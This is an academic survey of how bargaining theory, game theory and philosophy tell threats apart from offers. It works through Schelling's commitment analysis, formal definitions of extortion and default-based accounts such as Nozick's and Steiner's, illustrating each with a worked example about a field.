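# Formal distinctions between threats and offers in bargaining and game theory

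## The question and the game theory it needs

Threats and offers are both conditional proposals, in which one party tells another that what it will do depends on what the other does. A robber tells a passer-by, "If you give me your wallet I will leave you alone; if you don't, I will hurt you." A shopkeeper tells a customer, "If you give me three dollars I will give you this loaf; if you don't, I will keep it." Both speakers want money, and both attach a worse consequence to refusal than to compliance. Yet almost everyone would call the robber's proposal a threat and the shopkeeper's an offer. Game theorists, lawyers, philosophers and decision theorists have tried to define the difference precisely enough to settle cases where intuition is unclear.

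The distinction between threats and offers matters because many theorists hold that threats can coerce while offers cannot. Kiener explains in *Coercion* that coercion can invalidate a person's consent to a contract or a medical procedure and can reduce their blame for a wrong. Kiener traces most of the modern philosophical debate to an article that Robert Nozick published in 1969. Economists had taken up the subject earlier and approached it differently. The mathematician John Nash published a theory of bargaining in 1950 and extended it to threats in 1953, the economist Thomas Schelling wrote on bargaining tactics in 1956, and Daniel Ellsberg, then a strategic analyst, gave a lecture on the logic of blackmail in 1959.

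The two proposals have the same logical form. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* covers both with a single schema: P will bring about consequence C if and only if Q does A. The words "your money or your life" could come from a robber in an alley or from a company selling a life-saving drug. Kiener defines a threat as a proposal to make someone worse off if they do not comply, and an offer as a proposal to make them better off if they do. This definition needs a baseline against which to measure "worse off" and "better off". Using the ordinary course of events as the baseline correctly classifies the robbery as a threat, since passers-by who keep their wallets normally walk home unhurt, and the sale of the loaf as an offer, since customers who keep their three dollars normally go without it. This baseline is less helpful when people disagree about what the ordinary course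 of events is.

Writing the proposals as a game does not remove the problem. Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, gave the victim two choices, resist or comply, and the threatener two, accept or punish. The shopkeeper's proposal fits the same grid, since the customer refuses or pays and the shopkeeper hands over the loaf or withholds it. Ellsberg noted that carrying out a threat usually leaves the threatener worse off, while a shopkeeper who keeps a loaf usually loses nothing. But there are exceptions in both cases. A robber may enjoy violence, and a shopkeeper who refuses two dollars for a loaf that cost one, in order to keep a fixed price, gives up a profit.

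*Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on how threats work and how to prevent them, illustrates the point with an example. Two people have $10,000 each, and one of them has a button that costs $500 to press and destroys all of the other's money. The button's owner demands $1,000. If the victim pays, the owner ends with $11,000 and the victim with $9,000. If the victim refuses and the owner presses the button, the owner ends with $9,500 and the victim with nothing. Both are better off in the first outcome than in the second, just as a sale leaves both parties better off than no sale. The essay therefore treats the payoff structure of extortion as equivalent to that of bargaining over gains from trade, and looks elsewhere for the difference between them.

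### The vocabulary of bargaining

A *player* is any party with a choice to make, whether a person, a firm, a state or a computer program. A *payoff* is a number for how good an outcome is for a player, with higher numbers for better outcomes. The zero on the scale is a convention. *The Two Person Bargaining Problem* (Narahari, 2012) explains that in Nash's theory, adding a constant to all of one player's payoffs shifts the solution by the same constant and leaves the underlying problem unchanged. A negative payoff therefore does not prove that anyone has been harmed.

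Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, illustrate the other terms with two hot-dog vendors in a beach town. Each vendor goes either to the airport, where there are 80 customers, or to the beach, where there are 200. If both choose the same place, they split its customers equally. The first vendor makes $3 per customer and the second makes $1. Each does better at the beach whatever the other does, so without an agreement both go there and make $300 and $100. If the second vendor moved to the airport, the first would make $600 and the second $80. The *joint total*, the sum of the players' payoffs, would rise from $400 to $680, but the second vendor would make $20 less and so has no reason to move unless the first pays for the move.

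*Transferable utility* is the assumption that players can make such payments in a unit that each values equally. Chen (2008), in *Bargaining*, writes it as a transfer *t* that adds to one player's payoff exactly what it takes from the other's. *Utility Theories in Cooperative Games* separates the assumption into two requirements. The rules of the game must permit payments between the players, and the players' utilities must be such that money can transfer utility from one to another. A rich vendor and a poor one may be free to pay each other, but if a dollar matters far more to the poor one, the sum of their dollars doesn't measure their total welfare. Kalai and Kalai list two further limits: the players must be able to make binding agreements and must be risk-neutral.

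An outcome is *Pareto optimal* if no other available outcome makes one player better off without making another worse off. With transferable utility, only outcomes with the largest possible joint total qualify, because with any smaller total, someone could have received more money without anyone else receiving less. The largest total for the vendors is $680 a day. If they may not pay each other, under Nash's 1950 solution they toss a coin over who gets the beach and who goes to the airport. Their average earnings are then $420 and $140, or $560 together, so being able to pay each other is worth $120 a day to the pair.

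The *disagreement point* is the pair of payoffs that the players receive if bargaining fails, which for the vendors is $300 and $100 if failure means that both go to the beach. Narahari also calls it the status-quo point or the default point, and Demuynck (2026), in *Bargaining Solutions*, also calls it the threat point. The choice of name doesn't affect the arithmetic, but the ideas behind the names differ. The *default* is what would happen if nobody made a proposal, whereas the disagreement point is what happens after a proposal has failed. A player who can decide beforehand how to respond to failure may be able to make the disagreement point much worse than the default.

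A player's *maximin payoff* is the most it can guarantee itself whatever the others do. The first vendor's is $300, since a cart at the beach earns at least that much.

The last term, *commitment*, comes from the tactics of bargaining. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) described tactics that rest on a "voluntary but irreversible sacrifice of freedom of choice". A driver who approaches a narrow stretch of road too fast to stop makes such a sacrifice, and an oncoming driver who sees this has to give way. A commitment is *credible* if the other party has reason to expect the committed player to keep it.

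### Alice, Bob and the plain bargain

We can compare the theories with a small example. Bob owns a field beside Alice's house. He can build on it for himself (Build), lay it out for both of them to use (Share), or foul it so badly that both suffer (Wreck). Alice's only possible action is to pay Bob, in units that both value equally.

| Bob's choice | Alice's payoff | Bob's payoff | Joint total |
|---|---|---|---|
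| Build | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Share | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Wreck | -10 | -1 | -11 |

Suppose first that Wreck is impossible. If Alice and Bob never speak, Bob Builds, because Build gives him 4 and Share gives him 2. *Factors of extortion scenarios* tentatively suggests defining the default as what a player would have done if it were only maximising its own utility, which makes Build the default here. If Bob moves from Build to Share, he loses 2 and Alice gains 8, so their joint total rises by 6. They then only have to bargain over how to divide this surplus.

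If Alice pays Bob an amount *p* to Share, she ends with 8 − *p* and he ends with 2 + *p*. Bob will not accept a price below 2, since he would do better to Build, and Alice will not pay more than 8, since she would do better to let him. Any price in between leaves both at least as well off as Build, and every such outcome is Pareto optimal because the total is always 10. Efficiency therefore requires Bob to Share but does not determine what Alice should pay. Schelling called this the distributional side of bargaining, where more for one party means less for the other. He saw nothing in the logic of the situation that would fix a price, because at any price inside the range at least one side would have settled for less, and the other side knows it.

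Bargaining theorists usually fill the gap with a principle of equal gains. Nash's 1950 solution selects the outcome that maximises the product of the two players' gains over the disagreement point. If that point is Build, a price of *p* gives Alice a gain of 8 − *p* and Bob a gain of *p* − 2. These gains always add up to 6, and the product of two numbers with a fixed sum is largest when they are equal. At a price of 5, each player gains 3 and the product is 9; at a price of 4, the gains are 4 and 2 and the product is 8. So Alice pays 5, Bob Shares, and their final payoffs are 3 for Alice and 7 for Bob. Kalai and Kalai point out that when side payments are possible, the major bargaining solutions all give both players the largest possible equal gain over any fixed disagreement point.

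The same rule splits the vendors' surplus of $280 into $140 each, leaving them with $440 and $240. In the field example, the rule gives Alice and Bob equal gains, but Bob has a good use for the field without her, so he starts 4 ahead and ends with more than twice what Alice has.

Even this friendly bargain needs commitment. Once Bob has Shared, Alice would be better off keeping her 5, and if she pays in advance, Bob would be better off taking the money and Building. A contract, or anything else that binds them both, lets them reach (3, 7). Commitment is therefore part of ordinary exchange as well as extortion.

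Now put Wreck back. Bob gains nothing from it directly: compared with Build it costs him 5, and it costs Alice 10. Left to himself he would still Build. But he now has two proposals that he could make to Alice:

- "If you pay me, I will Share; otherwise I will Build."
- "If you pay me, I will Share; otherwise I will Wreck."

The wording differs by a single verb. Alice gets the same benefit in both cases if she pays, but her outcome if she refuses is different. She would pay up to 8 for Share if the alternative is Build, and up to 18 if the alternative is Wreck and she believes Bob, because refusing would then leave her at -10.

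How much Alice should expect to pay depends on the disagreement point, which the formal definition of a bargaining problem leaves open. Narahari lists three ways to choose it. The first uses the payoff each player can guarantee itself. Bob can still guarantee himself 4 by Building, but the possibility of Wreck lowers Alice's guarantee from 0 to -10, so the disagreement point is (-10, 4). None of Bob's three actions produces that pair, because Alice gets -10 only when Bob gives up his 4. The second uses an equilibrium of the game without agreements, a combination of choices from which neither player would depart alone. Here Bob Builds and Alice pays nothing, so the disagreement point is (0, 4), as in the plain bargain. The third derives the disagreement point from "rational threats", where each player chooses what to do if bargaining fails by considering how that choice will affect the bargain.

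Theorists disagree about how to analyze Bob's second proposal. For Schelling, such a threat is distinctive because Bob would not want to carry it out either before or after Alice refuses, so its success depends on whether he can commit himself to it. Philosophers following Nozick compare Alice's prospects with a default, but disagree over whether that default is what usually happens or what morality requires. A legal version asks whether Bob would have done the harm anyway if he could not have used it as a threat. Nash's 1953 theory does not need to distinguish threats from offers, because each player chooses its own fallback and the capacity to do harm counts as bargaining strength. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* objects that a player adopts such a fallback only because it knows the other will give in, and some decision theorists have looked for policies and bargaining rules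 under which threats of this kind gain nothing. The distinction also matters for measuring an agent's power, including an AI agent's. Two existing measures are empowerment (how much an agent's actions can influence the states it later observes) and attainable utility (how well it could do at a given goal from its present state). Both score a single agent's options without accounting for how it gains influence over others, so they do not distinguish between Alice paying Bob for a benefit and paying him out of fear.

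## Schelling's view: threats and promises as conditional commitments

If Alice refused to pay, Bob would be glad to Build but would want to back out of Wrecking the field. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960) based his account of threats on this difference. In his sense, you threaten someone when you assert that you will respond to their choice by doing something you would plainly prefer not to do once they had made it. Bob's difficulty is giving Alice a reason to believe that he would Wreck the field.

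Schelling was writing largely about nuclear deterrence, and he wanted to know how threats work. His definitions classify proposals by the proposer's incentives, regardless of whether the proposal wrongs anyone.

### Four things Bob could tell Alice

Schelling preferred to call a statement a *warning* if it describes what the speaker would want to do anyway, and a threat if it describes something the speaker would be reluctant to do. A landowner who tells a trespasser that he will call the police is usually giving a warning, while one who says he will shoot is usually making a threat. A warning gives the other side true information, and both sides may be better off when it works. For example, a firm that would match any price cut may spare itself and its rival a price war by saying so.

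A *promise* commits its maker to do something that the other party wants but that he would rather not do when his turn comes. People need promises whenever an agreement leaves one party an incentive to cheat. Schelling pointed out that the legal "right" to be sued is valuable because without it a company could not make a binding promise to repay a loan. He also described a kidnapper who would like to free his prisoner. The prisoner would gladly swear never to inform on him, but neither can find a way to make the oath binding.

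An *unconditional commitment* fixes what a player will do, whatever the other player does. Schelling's example is a buyer who makes a single final offer and would suffer an extreme penalty for changing it, so the seller can only accept or lose the sale. The buyer has in effect moved first. Threats and promises instead fix how a player will respond to the other's choice, so they only work on someone who has not yet moved.

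| What Bob tells Alice | What then happens | What Bob would now prefer | Schelling's term |
|---|---|---|---|
| "If you don't pay, I will Build." | Alice refuses | To Build | Warning |
| "If you don't pay, I will Wreck." | Alice refuses | To Build, which is worth 5 more to him | Threat |
| "If you pay, I will Share." | Alice pays in advance | To Build, which is worth 2 more to him | Promise |
| "My price for Sharing is 7 and I won't change it." | Alice offers 5 | To accept, which is worth 3 more than Building | Unconditional commitment |

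The third column shows the size of the temptation that each commitment has to overcome. "I will Build unless you pay" involves no temptation while Alice's alternative is to pay nothing. But if Bob has asked for 7 and Alice offers 5, he would end with 7 by accepting and only 4 by Building, so he needs to commit himself in advance to hold out for his price. A stubborn seller of something harmless therefore has the same kind of problem as an extortionist, and in this example the two problems are similar in size.

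### What success and failure cost

The person making the commitment loses when a threat fails or a promise succeeds. If Alice gives in to Bob's threat, he doesn't have to play Wreck, but if she refuses, keeping his word lowers his payoff by 5. If she accepts his promise, keeping it lowers his payoff by 2, and if she turns it down, he owes nothing. Slantchev's (2014) university lecture notes, *National Security Strategy*, give the same rule for dealings between states.

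The asymmetry affects how much a person should threaten or promise. Anyone who promises more than necessary has to deliver the excess, but an excessive threat usually goes unused because the other party complies. Schelling's example is a person who threatens to set off a grenade that would kill both parties when threatening to use tear gas would have been enough. If the target believes the threat and gives in, the excess does no harm. It does harm when it makes the threat hard to believe, or when something goes wrong and the threatener has to carry it out.

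Schelling argued that a threatener need not have less to lose than the target. The game theorists Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa had suggested otherwise, describing a threat with the phrase "This will hurt you more than it hurts me." Slantchev lists their view among the common errors that his lecture sets out to disprove. Schelling imagined someone at breakfast who threatens to blow his brains out over your new suit unless you hand him the last slice of toast. If you know that he has arranged things so that he must do it, you will decide about the toast exactly as if he had threatened to throw his eggs at you.

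The field example gives the same result. Suppose Wreck left Bob at -50 instead of -1. Alice would still get -10, so if she believes him, she compares -10 with what she would have after paying. Bob's own loss affects only whether she believes him and whether he is willing to take the risk. Schelling allowed that a threatener who fears a mistake or a misunderstanding has to weigh his own losses, but this is a reason for him to be careful and is not part of the definition of a threat.

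### The game tree, with and without commitment

Suppose that Alice either pays Bob 12 or refuses, and that Bob then decides what to do with the field. Game theorists solve such a game by *backward induction*, starting from the last move. If Alice has refused, Bob gets 4 from Build, 2 from Share and -1 from Wreck, so he Builds. If she has paid, each payoff is 12 higher, so he still Builds. Alice can predict this, so she refuses to pay, and she gets 0 while Bob gets 4.

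A *subgame* is the part of a game from a given point onward. The players' plans are *subgame perfect* if each plan is the best available from every such point, including points the players never expect to reach. Bob's plan to Wreck after a refusal fails this requirement, because he would do better to Build. His plan to Share after an advance payment also fails. Subgame perfection therefore rules out both empty threats and empty promises, and Bob's warning is the only one of his conditional statements that meets the requirement.

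*Commitment and Extortion* (Harrenstein, Brandt and Fischer, 2007) uses a small game to show how much the outcome depends on whether players can commit. Row picks top or bottom, then Column sees that choice and picks left or right. Each cell gives Row's payoff, then Column's.

| | Column picks left | Column picks right |
|---|---|---|
| Row picks top | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Row picks bottom | 1, 3 | 3, 1 |

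Without commitment, Column will pick left whatever Row does, because left gives Column 2 rather than 0 after top, and 3 rather than 1 after bottom. Row therefore picks top, and each gets 2. Suppose instead that Column can commit beforehand to picking right if Row picks top, and left if Row picks bottom. Top would then give Row 0 and bottom would give 1, so Row picks bottom and Column gets 3. Column never has to carry out the threat. This pair of plans is a Nash equilibrium, because neither player would gain by changing plan alone. The economist Reinhard Selten devised subgame perfection to exclude cases like this one, reasoning that Column would pick left once Row had picked top. Harrenstein and colleagues accept this argument when Column only chooses a move, but reject it when Column can make a binding commitment first.

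They then define an *extortion*. The players commit in a fixed order, each making its action depend on what the players who commit later will do. An extortion is a set of these commitments in which each player's is the best available given those already made. For two players, a simple procedure finds an extortion. The player who commits first picks the outcome it likes best and promises to do its part in it. It threatens to answer anything else the other player does with the response that would hurt that player most. If the other player would still rather defy it, the first player tries its next favourite outcome. An extortion of this kind consists of exactly one promise and a number of threats.

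The same procedure applies to the field. If Bob moves first, he commits to Share if Alice pays his price and to Wreck if she doesn't. She will pay anything below 18, so Bob ends with almost 20. Without Wreck, his worst available response is Build or something close to an ordinary refusal to sell, and he can get a price of just under 8. The definition counts both cases as extortion. It covers the most profitable use of a commitment, so it would also include a shopkeeper who could bind himself to a take-it-or-leave-it price.

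The outcome changes if Alice commits first. She can bind herself to pay slightly more than 2 if Bob Shares and nothing otherwise. Sharing then gives Bob slightly more than 4, which beats Building, and Alice keeps nearly all of the surplus. Threatening to Wreck does not help Bob, because Alice can no longer change what she will do. Harrenstein and colleagues prove that in a two-player game with conditional commitments, committing first never leaves a player worse off than committing second. This result can fail with three players, and it does not hold for unconditional commitments. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player who commits to rock first loses to paper. The proof also assumes that commitments are absolutely binding and that their order is fixed, whereas Schelling was mostly interested in how people manage to bind themselves and who does so first.

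### Making the commitment believable

Bob could make his threat credible with a deposit. Suppose he hands 6 to a neighbour, who will give it away if Alice refuses and Bob does anything other than Wreck. After a refusal, Build is now worth 4 - 6 = -2 to him, Share is worth -4, and Wreck is still worth -1. Wreck is now his best move, so his threat is credible under backward induction. The deposit must exceed 5, the amount Bob gives up by choosing Wreck over Build.

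Few people have such a convenient neighbour, and Schelling thought it remarkable that there was no simple, universal way to assume a commitment. He described many partial ones:

- A threatener can stake his reputation, so that backing down would cost him in later dealings.
- He can hand the decision to an agent who gains from carrying out the threat and bears none of the further costs.
- He can put himself where retreat is impossible, like a person who visibly carries explosives that any attack would set off.

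Slantchev gives a numerical example of this last method, which he calls burning bridges. Two states in a crisis each decide whether to escalate. If both do, each gets -5. If only one does, it gets 1 and the other gets -1. If neither does, both get 0. In the equilibrium he considers most realistic, each state escalates with probability 1/5 and gets -0.2 on average. If one state can first destroy its own option of backing down, and the other sees it do so, the other backs down and the first state gets 1.

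The terms of a threat must also be precise. Once a threat has failed, neither side wants it carried out, and both will look for a reading of its terms that excuses the threatener from acting. A target who sees such a loophole in advance will take the threat less seriously. This is one reason threateners prefer to break a large threat into small ones. Schelling's example is a donor country that wants to stop a recipient from misusing aid. Ending all aid would hurt both countries so much that the recipient may not believe the threat, but a small cut for each small misuse is believable, and the early cuts make the later ones more believable.

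By the same reasoning, Alice can defend herself by committing before Bob does or by making it impossible for him to reach her. Schelling noted that a kidnapper cannot expect a ransom if he can't communicate with the victim's family, and suggested, with some doubt about its practicality, a law confining the victim's friends and relatives as soon as a kidnapping occurred. Disbelieving a threat helps only before the threatener has committed himself, because a target who ignores a binding threat brings about the result that both wanted to avoid.

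Schelling's analysis also blurs his own distinction between threats and warnings. Once Bob has left his deposit with the neighbour, he would prefer to Wreck if Alice refused, so when he tells her this he is only reporting his incentives. Schelling acknowledged in a footnote that such a message is in effect a warning, and that the threatening act was the earlier one that changed the incentives. To classify Bob's proposal, we therefore need to know what he would have preferred before he left the deposit.

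### Leaving the harm partly to chance

Some harms would hurt the threatener so much that hardly anyone would believe a threat to inflict them with certainty. Saying "I may do it" doesn't help much, because the threatener still has the choice and the target can guess what he will choose. Schelling's solution was to let something outside the threatener's control determine whether the harm occurs. If two people are in a boat and one says, "Row, or I'll tip us over," the other probably won't believe it. But if the first person starts rocking the boat, so that it might tip over even if he doesn't want it to, the other has a reason to row. Schelling interpreted much of the Cold War this way, arguing that a limited war or a military alert frightens the other side because it raises the chance of a general war that neither government would choose.

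Suppose Bob demands 12 from Alice. If she pays, he Builds. If she refuses, a lottery he cannot stop triggers Wreck with probability *q*. Paying leaves Alice with 8 - 12 = -4, and refusing leaves her with -10*q* on average, so she pays if *q* is above 0.4. Threatening Wreck with certainty would therefore work no better than threatening it with a probability slightly above 40 per cent.

Bob loses less on average with the smaller threat when something goes wrong. Suppose there is one chance in five that Alice fails to pay for a reason unrelated to the size of the threat, perhaps because Bob's letter never arrives. If Bob has committed himself to Wreck with certainty, his expected payoff is 0.8 × 14 + 0.2 × (-1) = 11. With the lottery it is about 11.6. The gap widens if Wreck is worse for him. If Wreck gives him -50, his expected payoff from the certain threat is only 1.2, less than the 4 he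 would get by saying nothing, while the lottery gives him about 7.7. Schelling derived the general result that a threat of possible punishment is sometimes worth making when a threat of certain punishment is not.

### Deterrence and compellence

All of Schelling's categories apply both to threats meant to stop someone from acting, which is deterrence, and to threats meant to make someone act. He called the second kind "compellent" in 1960 and named it *compellence* in *Arms and Influence* (1966). In practice, the two differ in who has to start. If you park across a road, another driver has to decide whether to hit you, but if you want a car already parked there to move, you have to drive at it.

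Bob's threat is compellent because it demands that Alice act, in this case by paying. Slantchev concludes that compellence requires a deadline, because without one defiance looks the same as delay. Alice can say every day that she is thinking about it and never actually refuse. Slantchev criticises Adlai Stevenson, the American ambassador to the United Nations during the Cuban missile crisis, for telling the Soviets that he would wait for an answer until hell froze over, since they could have used the time to make their missiles operational. A deterrent threat can stand indefinitely, because the forbidden act itself shows that the target has defied it, but it is vulnerable to what Slantchev calls salami tactics, in which the other side advances in steps too small to trigger the response.

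A compeller can also start the harm at once and stop when the target complies. Schelling observed that a landlord gets tenants out more easily by cutting off the utilities than by threatening to evict them by force. This removes the problem of the deadline, since each day of delay harms the tenants, but the landlord must be able to bear inflicting the harm continuously.

The target of a threat also needs an assurance that the threatener won't take advantage of it if it complies. Schelling described a game in which the target gets 1 if it defies the threat and 0 if it complies, because the threatener then exploits it, so the target defies and the threat fails. If the threatener can also make a binding promise not to exploit the target, complying is worth 4 and the threat works. Schelling wrote that, for the same reason, a government that wants spies to reveal themselves has to promise them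 immunity as well as threaten them with relentless pursuit.

Bob has to assure Alice that he won't Wreck the field after she pays and that he will Share it. Keeping the first assurance requires no sacrifice, because he would rather Build than Wreck once she has paid. Keeping the second would leave him 2 worse off. He could drop the promise to Share and demand money only for not Wrecking the field. Alice would pay up to 10 for this, and Bob would then Build, as he would have done if he had never spoken to her.

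### Threats as changes to the game

Other economists have treated the subject formally, among them Klein and O'Flaherty (1993), in *A game-theoretic rendering of promises and threats*, and Jack Hirshleifer, in *Game-Theoretic Interpretations of Commitment*. The philosopher Henry Ian Schiller approaches it through language. In *Is that a threat?*, he argues that a speaker who makes a threat is trying to get the hearer to accept that they are now in a different game, one in which the hearer's preferred action is likely to bring retaliation.

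He illustrates this with two colleagues, Biggs and Wedge, and the last slice of pizza at a party. If Biggs takes it, he gets 5 and Wedge gets 0. If he leaves it, he gets 0 and Wedge gets 3. Wedge then says, "If you take the pizza I'll punch you," and if Biggs believes her, taking the slice is worth -10 to him. If a bystander named Luke had told Biggs that Wedge would punch him, Biggs would have received the same information, but Schiller classes Luke's remark as a warning because Luke can only describe the game, while Wedge is changing it.

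Schiller's account handles a case that is awkward for Schelling. A robber who enjoys violence would gladly hurt a victim who refused, so by Schelling's definition he is only giving a warning. Schiller treats a sadist as an especially credible threatener, which is closer to ordinary usage. His account also separates Bob's two proposals correctly. When Bob says he will Build unless Alice pays for Share, refusing leaves her at 0, where she was before, and she has gained the option of paying. When he says he will Wreck unless she pays, refusing takes her from 0 to -10.

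The account compares the new game with the one the parties had already accepted, and it is not always clear which game that was. Schiller says that if everyone knew of a convention that whoever takes the last slice gets punched, Wedge would not be threatening Biggs by mentioning it. He reports that when he informally asked people whether a sign reading "Trespassers will be shot" is a threat or a warning, they disagreed. If Bob had spoiled the field every summer for years, Alice might already have expected him to do it again, and his proposal would no longer worsen her prospects.

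### Which half is the threat?

Schelling noticed that threats and promises usually come together. A threat to destroy an enemy who attacks deters only if it implies a promise not to destroy one who doesn't. "I will Wreck the field unless you pay" and "I will spare the field if you pay" describe the same commitment. When a player has more than two possible responses, Schelling concluded, it is probably best to treat *threat* and *promise* as names for different aspects of one tactic, which he called "selective and conditional self-commitment". Harrenstein and colleagues reach a similar position, since they break every extortion into one promise and a set of threats and would do the same with a sale.

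The secret ballot shows how closely threats and promises are linked. A voter who cannot prove how he voted cannot sell his vote, because the buyer cannot check that he kept his side of the bargain. For the same reason, nobody can usefully threaten him. Schelling described the rule as a nuisance to the voter who would like a bribe and a protection to the one who fears coercion. It blocks both without anyone having to decide which proposals are bribes and which are threats.

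Commitment is therefore a poor test for coercion, although it helps explain why some threats work and others fail. A robber who would enjoy carrying out his threat coerces his victim without needing to bind himself. A seller who holds out for 7 when he would rather take 5 than lose the sale does need to bind himself, and his refusal, like a threat, leaves him worse off only if it fails, yet he isn't coercing the buyer. Alice has more to complain of when Bob proposes to Wreck the field, because refusing him would leave her with -10, and she would have had 0 if he had never made the proposal. Bob's incentives after her refusal don't show this, so we also have to know what he would have done with the field if he had said nothing.

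## Default-based views: what would have happened otherwise

If Bob had said nothing to Alice, he would have Built. Theorists use this kind of counterfactual in two tests for a threat. One compares what Alice gets if she refuses with what she would have had by default. The other checks whether Bob would still do the threatened act if he had no way of making demands. *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* calls an account "coercee-focused" if it explains coercion by the change in the target's situation, and reports that most philosophical work since Nozick's 1969 article has taken this form.

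### Nozick's baseline

*Coercion: Nozick* (2026), a handout for a university ethics course, lists Nozick's seven conditions for coercing someone into not doing something. The coercer threatens to bring about a consequence if the target acts, and this makes acting substantially less attractive. The coercer chooses the consequence partly because it has this effect. The target knows about the threat, does not act, and holds back partly to avoid the consequence. Finally, the consequence must leave the target worse off. If a listener says, "If you say another word, I'll turn my hearing aid off," the speaker may well stop talking, but Nozick did not count this as coercion, because talking to someone who can't hear does the speaker no harm.

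The condition about the coercer's reason separates threats from warnings. Suppose an employer tells workers that the firm will close if they vote for a union. If the employer would rather stay open and commits to closing only to influence the vote, the announcement is a threat. If the employer would close anyway and only wants to inform the workers, it is a warning. It is harder to classify an employer who would close anyway but makes the announcement to sway the vote. The handout compares this employer to a teacher who tells a lazy student that he is going to fail. The teacher speaks to change his behaviour, but she would fail him for his bad work whether or not she had spoken.

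Nozick distinguished threats from offers by asking whether the proposed consequence was worse or better than a baseline. Kiener explains that Nozick used two baselines, a statistical one for what normally happens and a moral one for what morality requires. They give different answers in Nozick's best-known example, in which a slave owner beats a slave every morning regardless of what the slave does. One day the owner says he will skip the next beating if and only if the slave performs a task. This is an offer by the statistical baseline but a threat by the moral one. When the two conflict, Nozick used whichever course of events the recipient prefers. The slave would rather not be beaten at all, so the moral baseline applies and the proposal is a threat.

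Nozick did not always use what morality requires as the baseline. *Power conferring legal rules as coercive offers?* contrasts the slave with another of his examples, a drug supplier who usually sells an addict a dose for $20 and now demands a disagreeable task as well. Morality hardly requires anyone to sell the drug, but the addict would prefer the usual sale, so that sale is the baseline and the supplier is threatening to withhold it.

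By the same reasoning, Nozick's test would class an ordinary price rise as a threat. A shop that sells bread at one price for a year and then raises it makes its customers worse off than they expected to be. According to *Coercion: Frankfurt* (2026), a handout from the same course, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt objected that a merchant who does this is only making a poorer offer. The objection applies to Bob too. If he had Shared the field for 5 every summer and asked for 7 this year, Alice would have expected to end with 3 and would get 0 if she refused, so the test would class his higher price as a threat.

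The philosopher Alan Wertheimer responded to such conflicts by allowing more than one baseline. *Coercion and coercive offers* (2026) describes his three tests. The statistical test sets the baseline by how the target's present position would develop without the proposer, the moral test by what the target has a right to, and the phenomenological test by how the target experiences the proposal. A proposal to save a drowning man for $10,000 is an offer under the statistical test, because he would otherwise drown, but a threat under the moral test if the rescuer has a duty to save him for free. *Notes to Coercion* adds that for Wertheimer the right baseline depends on what is at issue. A court deciding whether to enforce the $10,000 promise could therefore use a different baseline from someone who only wants to know whether the man gained by agreeing.

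### Steiner's throffers

Nozick's comparison concerns what happens if the target refuses. Steiner (1975) also considered what happens if the target complies. *Coercive Offers* sets out his definitions, which rank three outcomes by how desirable they are to the target: complying, refusing, and what would have happened without a proposal. The field example gives a case of each, with Build without a deal as the default.

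| Steiner's term | Alice's ranking | What Bob tells Alice | If she pays | If she refuses | No proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer | Paying is best; refusing equals no proposal | "Pay 5 and I will Share, or I will Build." | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Threat | No proposal is best, then paying, then refusing | "Pay 12 and I will Share, or I will Wreck." | -4 | -10 | 0 |
| Throffer | Paying is best, then no proposal, then refusing | "Pay 7 and I will Share, or I will Wreck." | 1 | -10 | 0 |

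A *throffer* combines a threat with an offer. When Bob demands 7, Alice gains by paying and loses by refusing. Share is worth only 8 to her, so if Bob demands more than 8, his proposal becomes a plain threat, even though the act he threatens is the same.

*Coercive Offers* objects that a target may prefer to decline an offer. If Bob proposed to Share for 9 and otherwise to Build, Alice would get -1 by paying and 0 by refusing. Most people would call this a bad offer, but it doesn't fit any of Steiner's rankings. We can avoid this problem by saying that a proposal contains a threat if refusing it leaves the target worse off than the default, whatever the target would get by complying. By this test, Bob threatens Alice whenever he says he will Wreck if she refuses, even if he asks for a lower price.

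### Armstrong's game tree

The mathematician Stuart Armstrong put the default into a game tree with two players, an extorter and a victim:

1. The extorter either lets the default happen, which ends the game, or makes a threat.
2. The victim either surrenders, which ends the game, or resists.
3. If the victim resists, the extorter either carries out the threat or backs down.

Armstrong's conditions concern how the players rank the tree's four possible endings. The last column below applies each condition to Bob's demand for 12, assuming that he Builds if he backs down.

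| Condition | What it excludes | Bob demands 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Surrender is the extorter's best outcome | Demands that would be pointless even if they succeeded | Bob gets 14, and at most 4 otherwise |
| Surrender is worse than the default for the victim | Proposals that the victim would be glad to have received and accepted | Alice gets -4 instead of 0 |
| Carrying out the threat is worse for the extorter than backing down | Acts that the extorter would want to do once the victim had refused | Bob gets -1 instead of 4 |
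| Carrying out the threat is worse for the extorter than the default | Acts that the extorter would have chosen without making any demand | Bob gets -1 instead of 4 |
| Carrying out the threat is worse for the victim than the default | Threats that leave the victim no worse off than before | Alice gets -10 instead of 0 |

The third condition is Schelling's test, since Bob must be reluctant to act once Alice has refused. The other conditions involve the default and the victim's payoffs. Armstrong regarded the last condition as the difference between extortion and a mere threat. He described trade negotiations as a series of threats to walk away, which don't count as extortion because walking away returns the other party to the default.

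This description of trade does not fit the other conditions well. Suppose surrender would leave the victim worse off than the default, but the extorter's act would not. The victim then does better by resisting even if the extorter carries out the threat, so no victim who knew this would give in. But buyers do give in to sellers who threaten to walk away, because they prefer the sale to no deal. A threat that meets Armstrong's second condition and succeeds against an informed victim must therefore also meet his last one, so his conditions no longer separate threats from extortion, as he wanted them to, when the threat works.

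The conditions also do not include fairness. Armstrong pointed out that people can extort fair treatment, and that many boycotts by the American civil rights movement would count as extortion under some choices of default.

Armstrong's main objection to his own model was that the parties often disagree about the default. In his example, a photographer takes pictures of an adulterous couple and sells them back to the couple for a lot of money, which looks like simple blackmail. But if the couple just happened to be in the background of a picture of other people, the photographer can say that he would normally have used the picture and is charging the couple for the favour of suppressing it. This is less convincing if he deliberately works where lovers meet, hoping for the extra income. In the last variation, no photographer deliberately works near lovers for this reason, but those who work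 elsewhere can't make a living and change jobs, so only those who work near the lovers remain.

In every version, the couple would rather pay than see the picture published. The versions differ in whether anyone would otherwise have taken the picture and in what would have happened to it. The photographer gains if the default is publication, and the couple gain if it is privacy.

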